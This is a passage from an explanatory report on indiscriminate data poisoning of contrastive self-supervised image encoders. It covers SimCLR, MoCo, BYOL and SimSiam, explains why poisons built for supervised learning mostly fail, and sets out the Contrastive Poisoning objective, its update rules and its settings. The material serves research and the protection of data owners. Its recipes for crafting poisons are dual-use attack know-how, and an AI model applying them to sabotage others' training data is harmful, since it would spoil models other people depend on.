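# Indiscriminate poisoning of contrastive self-supervised learning

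## What is indiscriminate poisoning of a contrastive learner?

Indiscriminate poisoning is an attack in which someone alters a machine learning model's training data so that the model does badly on all ordinary inputs. It is also called availability poisoning, because it leaves the trainer without a usable model. This report covers attacks on contrastive learning, which trains an image encoder without labels. The encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features. The attacker adds faint noise to the training images, which results in a poor encoder. Many later classifiers usually rely on the same encoder, so the damage affects all of them.

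The poisoner may be a saboteur, or may be the owner of the pictures, who wants to stop other people from training on them. When the owner does it, the altered pictures are called unlearnable examples. He, Zha and Katabi (2022) say they were the first to study the attack against contrastive learning, in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*. They also proposed Contrastive Poisoning, a poison designed for contrastive learning.

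### One training step

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the simplest of the algorithms in this literature. SimCLR is still a common reference point, and *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) uses it as the main example.

A training step starts with a batch of images. The program makes two altered copies of each one, called views, by cutting out a random patch and resizing it, sometimes mirroring it, shifting its colours and blurring it. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and all the other views in the batch are negatives. In a batch of 512 images, the size He, Zha and Katabi used for their small-image experiments, each view therefore has one positive partner and 1,022 negatives.

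The encoder turns every view into features. A small extra network, the projection head, then maps those features to a shorter vector, and the program computes the loss on the shorter vectors. (After training, the trainer throws the head away and keeps the encoder.) The program compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Write $s_+$ for a view's similarity to its positive partner and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for its similarities to the negatives. The loss for that view is

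$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(s_+/\tau)}{\exp(s_+/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(s_i/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. This is the InfoNCE loss; Chen and colleagues call their version NT-Xent. It is the ordinary loss of a classifier that has to pick the true partner out of $K+1$ candidates.

Suppose the temperature is 0.5, the similarity to the positive is 0.9, and there are two negatives, with similarities of 0.1 and 0.0. The three exponentials are $e^{1.8} = 6.05$, $e^{0.2} = 1.22$ and $e^{0} = 1$, which add up to 8.27. The positive's share is 6.05/8.27, or 0.73, and the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If all three candidates were equally similar, the loss would be $\log 3$, about 1.10. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 while keeping the original similarities reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.03.

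Gradient descent updates the encoder's weights according to the slope of the loss. In the example, the loss falls at a rate of 0.54 as the positive similarity rises, and it increases at rates of 0.30 and 0.24 as the similarities to the two negatives rise. The update therefore brings the two views of an image together and pushes other images away, with a stronger push on the nearer negative. The program averages the gradient over every view in the batch, updates the encoder and the head, and moves to the next batch. Poisoning experiments on small images typically run for 1,000 passes through the data.

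The loss measures only how well the encoder matches views, and an encoder can match views without recognising anything in the picture. Chen and colleagues observed this with unpoisoned photographs. Two crops of one photograph usually have a similar mix of colours, and colour histograms alone were enough to tell the images apart. When they applied augmentations one at a time, the networks could pick out the positive pair almost perfectly and still learned poor features. Distorting the colours as well as cropping largely prevented the networks from matching crops by colour. Increasing the colour distortion from one eighth of its default strength to full strength raised SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet (about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes) from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

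Colour was a shortcut, a pattern that lets a model achieve a low training loss without learning what the images show. This shortcut was already in the photographs, but a poisoner can try to add one deliberately in the form of noise. The noise has to remain detectable after the cropping, colour shifts and blurring used in contrastive training, which are heavier than the augmentations in ordinary supervised training.

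### SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam

Most of the poisoning experiments use one or more of four algorithms. One of them, SimCLR, takes its negatives from the current batch, so using more negatives requires a bigger batch.

*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, which avoids that limit by storing the outputs of recent batches in a queue and using them as negatives. To keep the stored outputs comparable from batch to batch, MoCo computes them with a momentum encoder, a second copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow running average of the first copy's. The poisoning papers use MoCo v2, which adds a nonlinear projection head and more augmentations (*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, 2023).

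BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), uses no negatives. It trains a network to predict its own momentum encoder's output for the other view of the same image, using a small added network called the predictor. The loss is $2 - 2s$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity between prediction and target. SimSiam (Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He, 2021) keeps the predictor and drops the momentum encoder. Both views go through the same encoder, and the gradient flows back through only one side at a time.

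Strictly speaking, BYOL and SimSiam are not contrastive, and Grill and colleagues distinguish BYOL from contrastive methods, but the poisoning literature groups all four methods together. An encoder that gave the same output for every image would minimize BYOL's loss, but Grill and colleagues never saw training produce one. They hypothesize that the predictor and the slow average together prevent it.

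He, Zha and Katabi tested SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, used the same main settings for those three and added SimSiam.

| Algorithm | Loss | Temperature | Share of old weights the momentum encoder keeps per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | InfoNCE | 0.5 | no momentum encoder |
| MoCo v2 | InfoNCE | 0.2 | 0.99 |
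| BYOL | mean squared error | none | 0.999 |
| SimSiam | similarity | none | no momentum encoder |

### Alignment and uniformity

A single loss value does not reveal which part of the job an encoder is doing well. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, split the job into two measurable properties. They take features scaled to length 1, so that every image is a point on a sphere. Alignment is how close together the two views of one image lie:

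$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\text{positive}} \big[\, \|f(x) - f(y)\|_2^{\alpha} \,\big], \qquad \alpha > 0$$

Uniformity is how evenly the features of all images spread over the sphere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y\,\text{independent}} \big[\, e^{-t\|f(x) - f(y)\|_2^2} \,\big], \qquad t > 0$$

Lower is better for both losses. Wang, Zhu and Gao set $\alpha$ and $t$ to 2. For vectors of length 1 the squared distance is $2 - 2s$, so the positive pair in the worked example, with similarity 0.9, has an alignment loss of 0.2. The two negatives lie at squared distances of 1.8 and 2.0, and averaging over just those two pairs gives a uniformity loss of about −3.8. An encoder that sent every image to the same point would have the best possible alignment loss, 0, but the worst possible uniformity loss, also 0.

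Wang and Isola proved that InfoNCE optimises both properties when the number of negatives $M$ is very large. Once $\log M$ is subtracted, the loss converges to

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)^{\top} f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\big[e^{f(x^-)^{\top} f(x)/\tau}\big]\Big]$$

The left-hand term is minimized only when the two views of every image have the same features. The right-hand term is minimized when the features cover the sphere evenly, provided some encoder can achieve that. With a finite training set, no encoder can do both exactly, because perfect alignment maps all the views of an image to one point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere. So the theorem describes the direction of training, and real encoders end up with a compromise between the two terms.

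These measures are useful for studying poisoning because a researcher can compute them separately on poisoned and clean images. If views of the same poisoned image lie close together but views of the same clean image do not, the encoder has been matching views using something that only the poisoned images contain.

### The linear probe

Neither measure directly tests how useful the encoder is for a task. The usual test is the linear probe. The trainer freezes the encoder, fits a linear classifier on its features using labelled images, and records the accuracy on images not used to train either one. A linear classifier can do little to compensate for bad features, so its accuracy mostly reflects the quality of the encoder's features.

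On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, He, Zha and Katabi measured accuracies of 91.8% for SimCLR and MoCo v2 and 92.2% for BYOL on unpoisoned data. Guessing would give 10%, but the floor is higher because even an encoder that has learned nothing passes on some information about its input. Grill and colleagues fitted a linear probe to a randomly initialised network and got 1.4% on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%.

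Researchers must also choose which images to train the classifier on. A clean probe uses unaltered labelled images, so it tests whether the encoder still extracts anything useful from normal pictures. A poisoned probe uses the altered images with their labels, so the noise can mislead the classifier as well as the encoder. The test images are clean in both cases. He, Zha and Katabi used the clean probe, while Wang, Zhu and Gao mainly used the poisoned one. This choice changes the results, so accuracies from the two papers are not directly comparable.

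### What the poisoner can do

The formal setting in He, Zha and Katabi starts from a clean training set $\mathcal{D}_c$. The poisoner chooses a perturbation $\delta(x)$ for each image $x$ and releases

$$\mathcal{D}_p = \{\, x + \delta(x) : x \in \mathcal{D}_c \,\}, \qquad \|\delta(x)\|_\infty \le 8/255$$

The trainer then runs contrastive learning on the result and fits a probe:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f L_{\text{con}}(f, \mathcal{D}_p), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g L_{\text{class}}(g \circ \hat{f}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{probe}})$$

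Here $\hat{f}$ is the trained encoder, $\hat{g}$ is the linear classifier, $L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss, $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss (cross-entropy), and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{probe}}$ is the labelled set for the probe. The poisoner wants the combined classifier $\hat{g} \circ \hat{f}$ to have the lowest possible accuracy on clean test images.

The limit of 8/255 is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the poisoner may change each by at most 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The limit is meant to keep people from noticing the change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, and the poisoner can adjust each of them separately. Random noise within the same budget does very little, so an effective poison needs a carefully chosen pattern. In He, Zha and Katabi's experiments, random noise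 lowered SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 90.4%.

The noise can be sample-wise, with a separate perturbation for each image, or class-wise, with one perturbation shared by all images of a class. The poisoner needs the labels to make class-wise noise, even though the contrastive trainer never uses them.

By default, the poisoner alters every training image but cannot change labels or control the network's architecture, starting weights or training procedure. The poisoner may or may not know which algorithm the trainer will run. Even with that knowledge, optimising the noise is difficult, because testing a noise pattern requires training an encoder on the poisoned images. One training run on CIFAR-10 took He, Zha and Katabi 8 to 10 hours on four graphics cards. Testing many candidate patterns this way would take too long, so practical attacks rely on approximations.

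Targeted poisoning and backdoor attacks also tamper with training data, but their aims are narrower. Targeted poisoning makes the trained model misclassify one chosen image. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger the attacker picked in advance, such as a small patch. Both can leave accuracy on ordinary images intact, so a trainer who checks only that accuracy may not notice them. The same check reveals indiscriminate poisoning, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

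### Saboteurs and owners

Whether this visibility is a weakness depends on the poisoner's aim. A saboteur wants to spoil somebody else's model, but a trainer who sees the accuracy collapse may discard the data and start again. An owner who poisons pictures before publishing them wants to keep others from training on them, and still succeeds if the trainer notices and gives up. He, Zha and Katabi mention both uses. They cite a company that collected billions of face images without consent to build a face recognition system as an example of what owners fear.

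The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the party that adds the noise may be called the attacker or the defender. He, Zha and Katabi call that party the attacker and the party that trains on the poisoned data the victim. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works on unlearnable data and on removing knowledge from trained models, call the data's owner the defender and the unauthorised trainer the adversary. The neutral words "poisoner" and "trainer" avoid the conflict.

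Zhang and colleagues also define a dataset as unlearnable if, with probability at least $1 - a$, a model trained on it scores no more than some small value $u$ on test data. The owner wants $a$ and $u$ to be as small as possible for every learning algorithm a trainer might choose. This standard is demanding, and they concede that in practice an owner can usually check it only by experiment, on a finite list of models and algorithms. A saboteur who knows the trainer's set-up has an easier task, because the poison only has to work against that set-up.

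The default setting, in which every image is poisoned, fits a data owner better than a saboteur. He, Zha and Katabi give the examples of a hospital sharing pathology slides and a weather service sharing satellite images, either of which could poison all or most of the data before release. A saboteur who adds pictures to a large web collection would normally control only part of it, as would a private person whose photographs a company mixes with millions of others.

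The two cases also differ in what clean data the trainer is likely to have. Wang, Zhu and Gao defend the poisoned probe by assuming that a careful owner has never released the originals, so a data collector has no clean copies for fitting a probe. A sabotaged trainer might well have a small labelled set that the saboteur never touched, and the clean probe matches that situation more closely.

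## Why do most poisons made against supervised learning fail here?

Researchers built many poisons against supervised learning before anyone tried to poison contrastive learning. Most of them sharply reduce the accuracy of a network trained with labels but barely affect SimCLR. A trainer who suspects such a poison can therefore switch to contrastive learning and use the labels only to train the linear probe.

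A supervised trainer fits a network directly to the labels by minimising the cross-entropy loss. Ideally, the poisoner would choose the noise that gives the trained network the highest possible loss on clean images. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write this as

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

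Here $F$ is the network, $\theta$ its weights, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of clean images. As in the contrastive case, solving this directly would take too much computation, so practical methods replace it with an easier problem.

### Error-minimising noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, leave the clean test images out of the problem and choose noise that makes the training loss as low as possible:

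$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Both minimisations lower the same loss, one by changing the weights and the other by changing the noise. The poisoner trains a source network on the noisy images for a few steps and then updates each noisy image $x'$ with

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x'_t),\,y))\big)$$

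This update moves every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the loss. The function $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls back any value that has moved more than 8 levels from the original. After several updates the poisoner returns to training the network, and keeps alternating between the two until the network's error rate drops below a set threshold. For class-wise noise, the poisoner uses the images of a class in turn to update one shared perturbation.

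Huang and colleagues reasoned that an image whose loss is already near zero has little influence on the weights, so the trainer's network learns little from its content. They tested the noise on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. Accuracy on clean test images fell from about 95% to 19.9% with sample-wise noise and to 16.4% with class-wise noise.

### Error-maximising noise

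Fowl and colleagues took the opposite approach. They trained a network on clean images, froze it, and adjusted the noise in 250 steps so that the frozen network would misclassify the images. They then used the resulting adversarial examples, which researchers had previously used to attack trained models, as training data.

In the simpler version, the noise raises the frozen network's loss for the true label. In the other version, the poisoner assigns each class $y$ a wrong class $g(y)$ and lowers the loss for that:

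$$\min_{\delta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big)$$

where $\theta^*$ are the frozen weights. Suppose $g$ assigns ostriches to hens. Every picture of a hen gets noise that makes the frozen network classify it as an ostrich, but it keeps the label "hen". A network trained on these pictures learns to associate ostrich features with that label, and will tend to classify real ostriches as hens.

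Accuracy can therefore fall below chance. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, ResNet-18 scored 6.3% with the simpler version and 7.3% with shifted labels. The gap was much larger on ImageNet, where the simpler version lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 36.6% and shifted labels lowered it to 1.5%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the simpler noise pushes most images towards a few of the 1,000 classes, which makes the noise's features less useful for telling the labels apart.

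When the poisoned images were relabelled with the classes that the frozen network predicted, networks trained on them did almost as well as networks trained on clean images. This is strong evidence that the noise contains real features of the wrong class.

Huang and colleagues had earlier found that sample-wise error-maximising noise was ineffective even against supervised training. They generated the noise with 20 steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250. But Fowl and colleagues report that a wide range of settings works, so the number of steps may not explain their different results.

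### The label as a shortcut

Yu (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that when each perturbation is given its picture's label, the perturbations are almost linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier can recover nearly all the labels from the noise alone. A network can therefore achieve a low training loss by detecting the noise. Yu then synthesised noise with this property directly, and it was as damaging as optimised noise. Generating it for ImageNet took several seconds, whereas earlier attacks needed dozens of hours.

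A classifier can detect a change of only 8 levels by adding it up over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Suppose the images of one class carry a random pattern of +8s and −8s, and the images of another class carry the same pattern with the signs reversed. A linear classifier can multiply each pixel value by the sign of the pattern at that position and sum the results. The noise contributes 8 × 3,072 = 24,576 to the sum, positive for one class and negative for the other. The picture's values have no relation to the pattern, so they mostly cancel. If they typically lie 60 levels from the average, they contribute about 60 × √3,072, or 3,300, which is about a seventh of the noise's contribution.

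Huang and colleagues' control experiments fit this explanation. Random noise drawn separately for each image did little harm. One random pattern per class eventually prevented the network from learning anything useful, though stopping training early, at around the fifteenth pass through the data, could avoid this.

Sample-wise error-minimising noise is less obviously tied to the label, because the poisoner optimises each image's perturbation separately. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, tested how much this noise depends on the individual image by giving each image the noise made for another image of the same class. Supervised accuracy rose from 15.9% to 30.7%, still far below the 93.8% on clean data. Some of the effect therefore depends on matching the noise to its image, but most of it carries over to any image with the same label. Yu's synthetic noise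 lost no effectiveness, with accuracies of 14.1% before the swap and 13.6% after.

### What happens to SimCLR

When Ren and colleagues trained SimCLR on images with error-minimising noise, its accuracy dropped by only 0.2 percentage points. The same kind of noise had lowered supervised accuracy from 93.8% to 14.7%. They saw a similar contrast with Yu's synthetic noise.

He and colleagues got the same result with three contrastive algorithms and a clean probe. Under error-minimising noise, SimCLR scored 91.3%, MoCo v2 90.9% and BYOL 91.6%, all within a point of their accuracy on unpoisoned data. A supervised network trained on the same images scored 19.9%. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, where SimCLR scored 89.5% under this noise and 91.7% without it.

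Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing thirteen supervised poisons on SimCLR with a poisoned probe. Ten left its accuracy between 86.1% and 90.6%, compared with 91.3% on clean data. The ten used very different methods. One changes a single pixel, and three were designed to withstand adversarial training, a defence that adds worst-case noise to the training images.

The three exceptions all use error-maximising noise. The strongest, a self-ensemble variant, generates its noise from several checkpoints saved during training instead of from one finished network. The table gives six of the thirteen results.

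| Poison | Alignment gap | Uniformity gap | SimCLR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu's synthetic noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 90.6% |
| Error-minimising | 0.05 | 0.03 | 89.0% |
| Noise from a trained auto-encoder (strongest of the ten) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 86.1% |
| Error-maximising, shifted labels | 0.18 | 0.44 | 48.4% |
| Error-maximising, simpler version | 0.17 | 0.77 | 41.5% |
| Error-maximising, self-ensemble | 0.24 | 0.25 | 37.3% |

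Each gap is the encoder's alignment or uniformity loss on clean images minus the same loss on poisoned images. A small gap suggests that the encoder handles clean and poisoned images similarly, so a classifier fitted to one also works on the other. Across these thirteen poisons and three designed for contrastive learning, SimCLR's accuracy correlated with the alignment gap at −0.82 and with the uniformity gap at −0.88.

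Synthetic noise, the most purely label-coded poison in the comparison, did the least damage. Error-maximising noise also contains features of real objects, which may be why it behaves differently. Its effect is harder to determine, however, because He and colleagues' clean probe measured 81.5% accuracy for SimCLR under this noise.

### The loss has no labels in it

He and colleagues argue that supervised poisons fail because the contrastive loss doesn't use labels. When all the images in a class share a pattern, a network can reduce cross-entropy almost to zero by detecting it. But to minimise the contrastive loss, the encoder has to pick out the other view of the same image, and the shared pattern cannot distinguish that image from others in its class.

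In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, each view has 1,023 candidates for its partner. About 50 other images belong to the same class, and both views of each carry the same pattern. An encoder that detected only the pattern could narrow the choice to about 101 candidates, but would then have to guess among them.

Narrowing the choice still lowers the loss a good deal. At SimCLR's temperature of 0.5, an encoder that gives every image the same output has a loss of log 1,023, or about 6.9. If it spreads the ten classes as far apart as possible and ignores all other differences, the loss is about 5.3. If it matches the two views of each image perfectly and places all other images at right angles, the loss is about 4.9. To get from 5.3 to 4.9, the encoder has to distinguish images that carry the same noise, so it has to use the pictures themselves. At a temperature of 0.2, these last two losses would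 be about 4.7 and 2.1, so using the pictures would lower the loss by more.

A pattern that encodes the class label can partly mislead a contrastive encoder, so the missing labels do not fully explain why these poisons do so little. In support of this, He et al. optimised class-wise noise, which adds the same perturbation to every image in a class, against the contrastive loss, and SimCLR's accuracy fell to 68.0%.

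### The augmentations remove the pattern

The other obstacle is that contrastive training uses heavier augmentations. In their supervised runs on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues only shifted images by a few pixels and sometimes mirrored them. In their contrastive runs, they used the usual cropping and colour changes and also converted some views to grey.

Even a small shift of the image destroys some patterns. In the example with random +8s and −8s, after a shift of one pixel the noise no longer matches the signs of the linear classifier's weights, and its contribution drops from 24,576 to about 440. A poisoner can avoid this by using smooth patterns, such as broad patches of faint colour, which look almost the same after a small shift. Smooth patterns work against supervised training, but the colour changes in contrastive training can remove them.

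Converting a pixel to grey replaces its red, green and blue values with

$$0.299\,R + 0.587\,G + 0.114\,B$$

Suppose a poisoner marks one class by adding 8 to red and subtracting 4 from green, and marks another class with the opposite change. The two classes then differ by 16 levels of red and 8 of green. Converting the images to grey reduces the first mark to 0.299 × 8 − 0.587 × 4, or about 0.04 of a level, and the difference between the classes to less than a tenth of a level. Adding 8 to all three colours would survive the conversion, but brightness changes that vary randomly from view to view would hide it. For example, multiplying brightness by 1.2 raises a pixel value of 120 to 144, a change three times the size of the perturbation budget.

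Wang and colleagues make the same point about grayscale conversion, which they say suppresses low-frequency shortcuts (patterns that vary slowly across the image). Their own version of the error-minimising attack does harm SimCLR, and its noise changes over shorter distances than ordinary error-minimising noise.

The poisoned probe gives indirect evidence that the encoder discards the label pattern. If the pattern reached the features, the linear classifier could rely on it and would then do badly on clean test images. But accuracy stayed at 86% or above with ten of the thirteen supervised poisons, so very little of the pattern can have reached the features in those cases.

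Wang and colleagues' attack provides more direct evidence. They kept the supervised loss and labels but applied contrastive augmentations while generating error-minimising noise, and this noise reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 52.4%. SimCLR's loss still contained no labels, so augmentation looks like the bigger obstacle for a supervised poison. The experiment does not fully separate the two explanations, because the noise was also less clustered by class.

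### How much does separability explain?

Yu's account implies that separable noise should be damaging. Zhu and colleagues tested whether more separable noise does more damage, using nine attacks, including one of their own, on supervised ResNet-18 networks. They measured separability as the training accuracy of a linear network, fitted once to the noise alone and once to the poisoned images.

They then compared the ranking of the attacks by separability with their ranking by lost test accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.03 for the noise alone and 0.28 for the poisoned images. Error-minimising noise was 99.3% separable but was the weakest of the nine attacks, leaving the network with 24.2% test accuracy. Autoregressive noise, in which each pixel's value depends on its neighbours, was only 42.1% separable but cut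 test accuracy to 17.4%.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on images with error-minimising noise. Its test accuracy was 32.1%, 7 points below the 39.1% it reached when trained on clean data, while ResNet-18 lost 70 points. If the noise were only a linear shortcut, one might expect it to hurt a linear model at least as much, although a model that starts at 39% has less accuracy to lose.

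They propose a different measure, the mutual information between the features $Z$ of clean images and the features $Z'$ of their poisoned versions:

$$I(Z,Z') = \int \log\left(\frac{dP_{Z,Z'}}{d(P_Z \times P_{Z'})}\right) dP_{Z,Z'}$$

Mutual information is zero when the two sets of features are independent, and grows as one becomes easier to predict from the other. The estimate was 0.71 for clean data, 0.67 with random noise, 0.64 with error-minimising noise and 0.50 with the paper's own attack, which was designed to reduce mutual information. The rank correlation between the drop in mutual information and the drop in accuracy was 0.78.

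Mutual information's lead over the separability correlations of 0.03 and 0.28 is smaller than it looks, and it rests on very few data points. The published values give 0.78 for mutual information only if random noise counts as a tenth attack, whereas the separability figures use nine. On the same nine attacks, the correlation for mutual information is 0.70, and without Zhu and colleagues' own attack it is 0.57. If random noise also ranked last for separability, adding it would raise the separability correlations to 0.30 and 0.48.

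All nine attacks are also strong, leaving accuracies between 10% and 24%. The correlations therefore show that separability is a poor measure for ranking strong attacks. This is compatible with Yu's finding that separable noise is enough to ruin a supervised network. The autoregressive attack shows that a poison can also work without linear separability.

That attack's noise is hard to separate linearly, yet in Wang and colleagues' comparison it left SimCLR at 88.8%, almost the same as highly separable error-minimising noise did. Linear separability therefore cannot explain why supervised poisons fail on SimCLR. Zhu and colleagues calculated their correlations only for supervised networks, so their results do not show whether mutual information would predict the damage to a contrastive encoder any better.

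## How does Contrastive Poisoning work?

Contrastive Poisoning adapts the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues, which makes the supervised loss easy to reduce. He and colleagues instead chose noise that makes the contrastive loss easy to reduce. This noise makes the two views of an image easy to match, so an encoder can do well in training by detecting the noise and largely ignoring the picture.

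### The objective

The poisoner looks for encoder weights $\theta$ and noise that together make the contrastive loss as low as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\{x_i\}_{i=1}^{B}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255} L_{\text{con}}\big(f_\theta;\,\{x_i+\delta_i\}_{i=1}^{B}\big)\Big]$$

Here $B$ is the number of images in a batch and $\delta_i$ is the noise on image $x_i$. The encoder $f_\theta$ stands in for the one that the trainer will later train from scratch. The poisoner releases only the noisy images.

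In supervised training, an image's loss depends on that image and its label, but the contrastive loss depends on the whole batch. The gradient on an image's noise therefore pulls that image's two views together and pushes them away from the views of other images.

The objective does not include accuracy on clean images, which is what the poisoner wants to lower. An encoder could in principle use the noise to get a low loss and still learn to recognise objects, so only an experiment can show whether the noise spoils the encoder. In He and colleagues' main test, sample-wise noise lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 91.8% to 44.9%, measured with a clean probe.

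A 2022 draft by He and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, adapted from Fowl and colleagues' error-maximising noise. They trained an encoder on clean images, froze it, and altered the images over 200 gradient steps to raise its contrastive loss. SimCLR still reached 80.2% on the resulting images. This version may have been so much weaker because contrastive training has no labels for the noise to contradict.

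### The algorithm

The poisoner's program alternates between the encoder and the noise. Each round has two stages:

1. The program draws a batch, adds the current noise, makes two views of each image and computes the contrastive loss. It then updates the encoder's weights by one step of gradient descent and leaves the noise unchanged. It repeats this for $T_\theta$ batches.
2. The program draws a batch, keeps the weights fixed, and changes the noise by $T_p$ small steps. It repeats this for $T_\delta$ batches.

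Each small step is the signed-gradient update that Huang and colleagues used, now applied to the contrastive loss:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_i - \eta_\delta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_i} L_{\text{con}})\big)$$

The step size $\eta_\delta$ is 0.8/255, a tenth of the 8/255 perturbation budget, so noise that starts at zero can reach the limit in ten steps. As before, $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the noise within the budget.

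After the last round, the poisoner adds the noise to the images and releases them. The final paper gives these settings:

| Setting | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds ($T$) | 600 | 200 |
| Encoder updates per round ($T_\theta$) | 100 | 20 |
| Noise updates per round ($T_\delta$) | 100 | 20 |
| Steps per noise update ($T_p$) | 5 | 1 |
| Step size | 0.8/255 | 0.8/255 |

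He et al. explain that sample-wise noise needs more updates because every image has its own perturbation. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each with 3,072 values, sample-wise noise has about 154 million values, compared with only 30,720 for class-wise noise across the ten classes.

A batch of 512 images updates only about 1% of the sample-wise perturbations, but it updates all ten class-wise perturbations because it contains about 51 images of each class. Over the whole run, each image's perturbation gets about 3,070 steps and each class's perturbation gets 4,000. The longer schedule for sample-wise noise therefore mostly makes up for the smaller share of perturbations updated per batch.

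For class-wise noise, the program switches between the two stages more often. Many images in a batch update the same perturbation, so it can quickly overfit to the encoder's current weights. He et al. wanted to avoid this because the noise has to work throughout the encoder's training. The trainer will start from new random weights, and noise that suits only a half-trained encoder might have no effect at first, so the trainer's encoder could start learning from the pictures.

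The 2022 draft gives 200 rounds for sample-wise noise and 600 for class-wise noise, while the final paper gives the reverse. Both versions report the same accuracies for these attacks, so one of them probably misprints the numbers of rounds.

For sample-wise noise, the reported running time fits the draft's 200 rounds better than the final paper's 600. Training an encoder for 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10 took 8 to 10 hours, and generating the noise took 8 to 12 hours on the same hardware. Each round involves about one pass to update the encoder and five to update the noise. If all passes take about the same time, 200 rounds are equivalent to about 1,200 training passes, or 10 to 12 hours, and 600 rounds to about 3,700 passes, or at least 30 hours.

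### Why class-wise noise needs labels

To update the perturbation $\delta_c$ of class $c$, the program adds up the gradients of all the images in the batch that belong to the class, and then takes the sign:

$$\delta_c \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta_c - \eta_\delta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \nabla_{x_i} L_{\text{con}}\Big)\Big)$$

Suppose a batch contains three pictures of horses, and the gradients for the red value of one pixel are +0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. They add up to +0.1, so the program lowers the shared noise at that position by 0.8 levels. Raising the noise would have reduced the loss for two of the three pictures, but their combined gradient was smaller than the third picture's.

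The labels $y_i$ appear only in this sum, where they determine which images share a perturbation. The loss is still the ordinary contrastive loss. Only the sample-wise version works without labels, although Wang and colleagues describe Contrastive Poisoning as needing no label information.

He et al. list the need for labels as a limitation, and add that all earlier indiscriminate attacks had it too. This limitation matters little to an owner who publishes a labelled dataset, but a saboteur using unlabelled web pictures would have to label them first.

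### Passing gradients back through the augmentations

He and colleagues write on their project page that passing the gradient back through both the augmentations and the momentum encoder is important to the attack.

The poisoner adds the noise before the trainer crops and recolours the image, so the encoder never receives the noise in its original form. Write $I_j$ for one of the values in the poisoned image and $O_k$ for one of the values in the view. The gradient on the noise is

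$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta_j} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial O_k}\,\frac{\partial O_k}{\partial I_j}$$

Ordinary training changes only the weights, so it doesn't need the factor $\partial O_k/\partial I_j$, and standard augmentation code doesn't have to compute it. The poisoner needs this factor for every augmentation in use.

A brightness change multiplies every value by a factor $r_b$:

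$$O = r_b \cdot I, \qquad \frac{\partial O_j}{\partial I_j} = r_b$$

If the brightness factor is 1.2 and the gradient at a value in the view is 0.5, the gradient on the noise is 0.6. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so a brightness change alone doesn't affect a step based on a single view. But when the program adds gradients from several views, a view with a factor of 1.2 counts twice as much as one with a factor of 0.6.

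Conversion to grey has a stronger effect. All three colour values in the view become $0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$, so a change in any one colour of the original changes all three values in the view. If the gradients at those three values are $g_R$, $g_G$ and $g_B$, then

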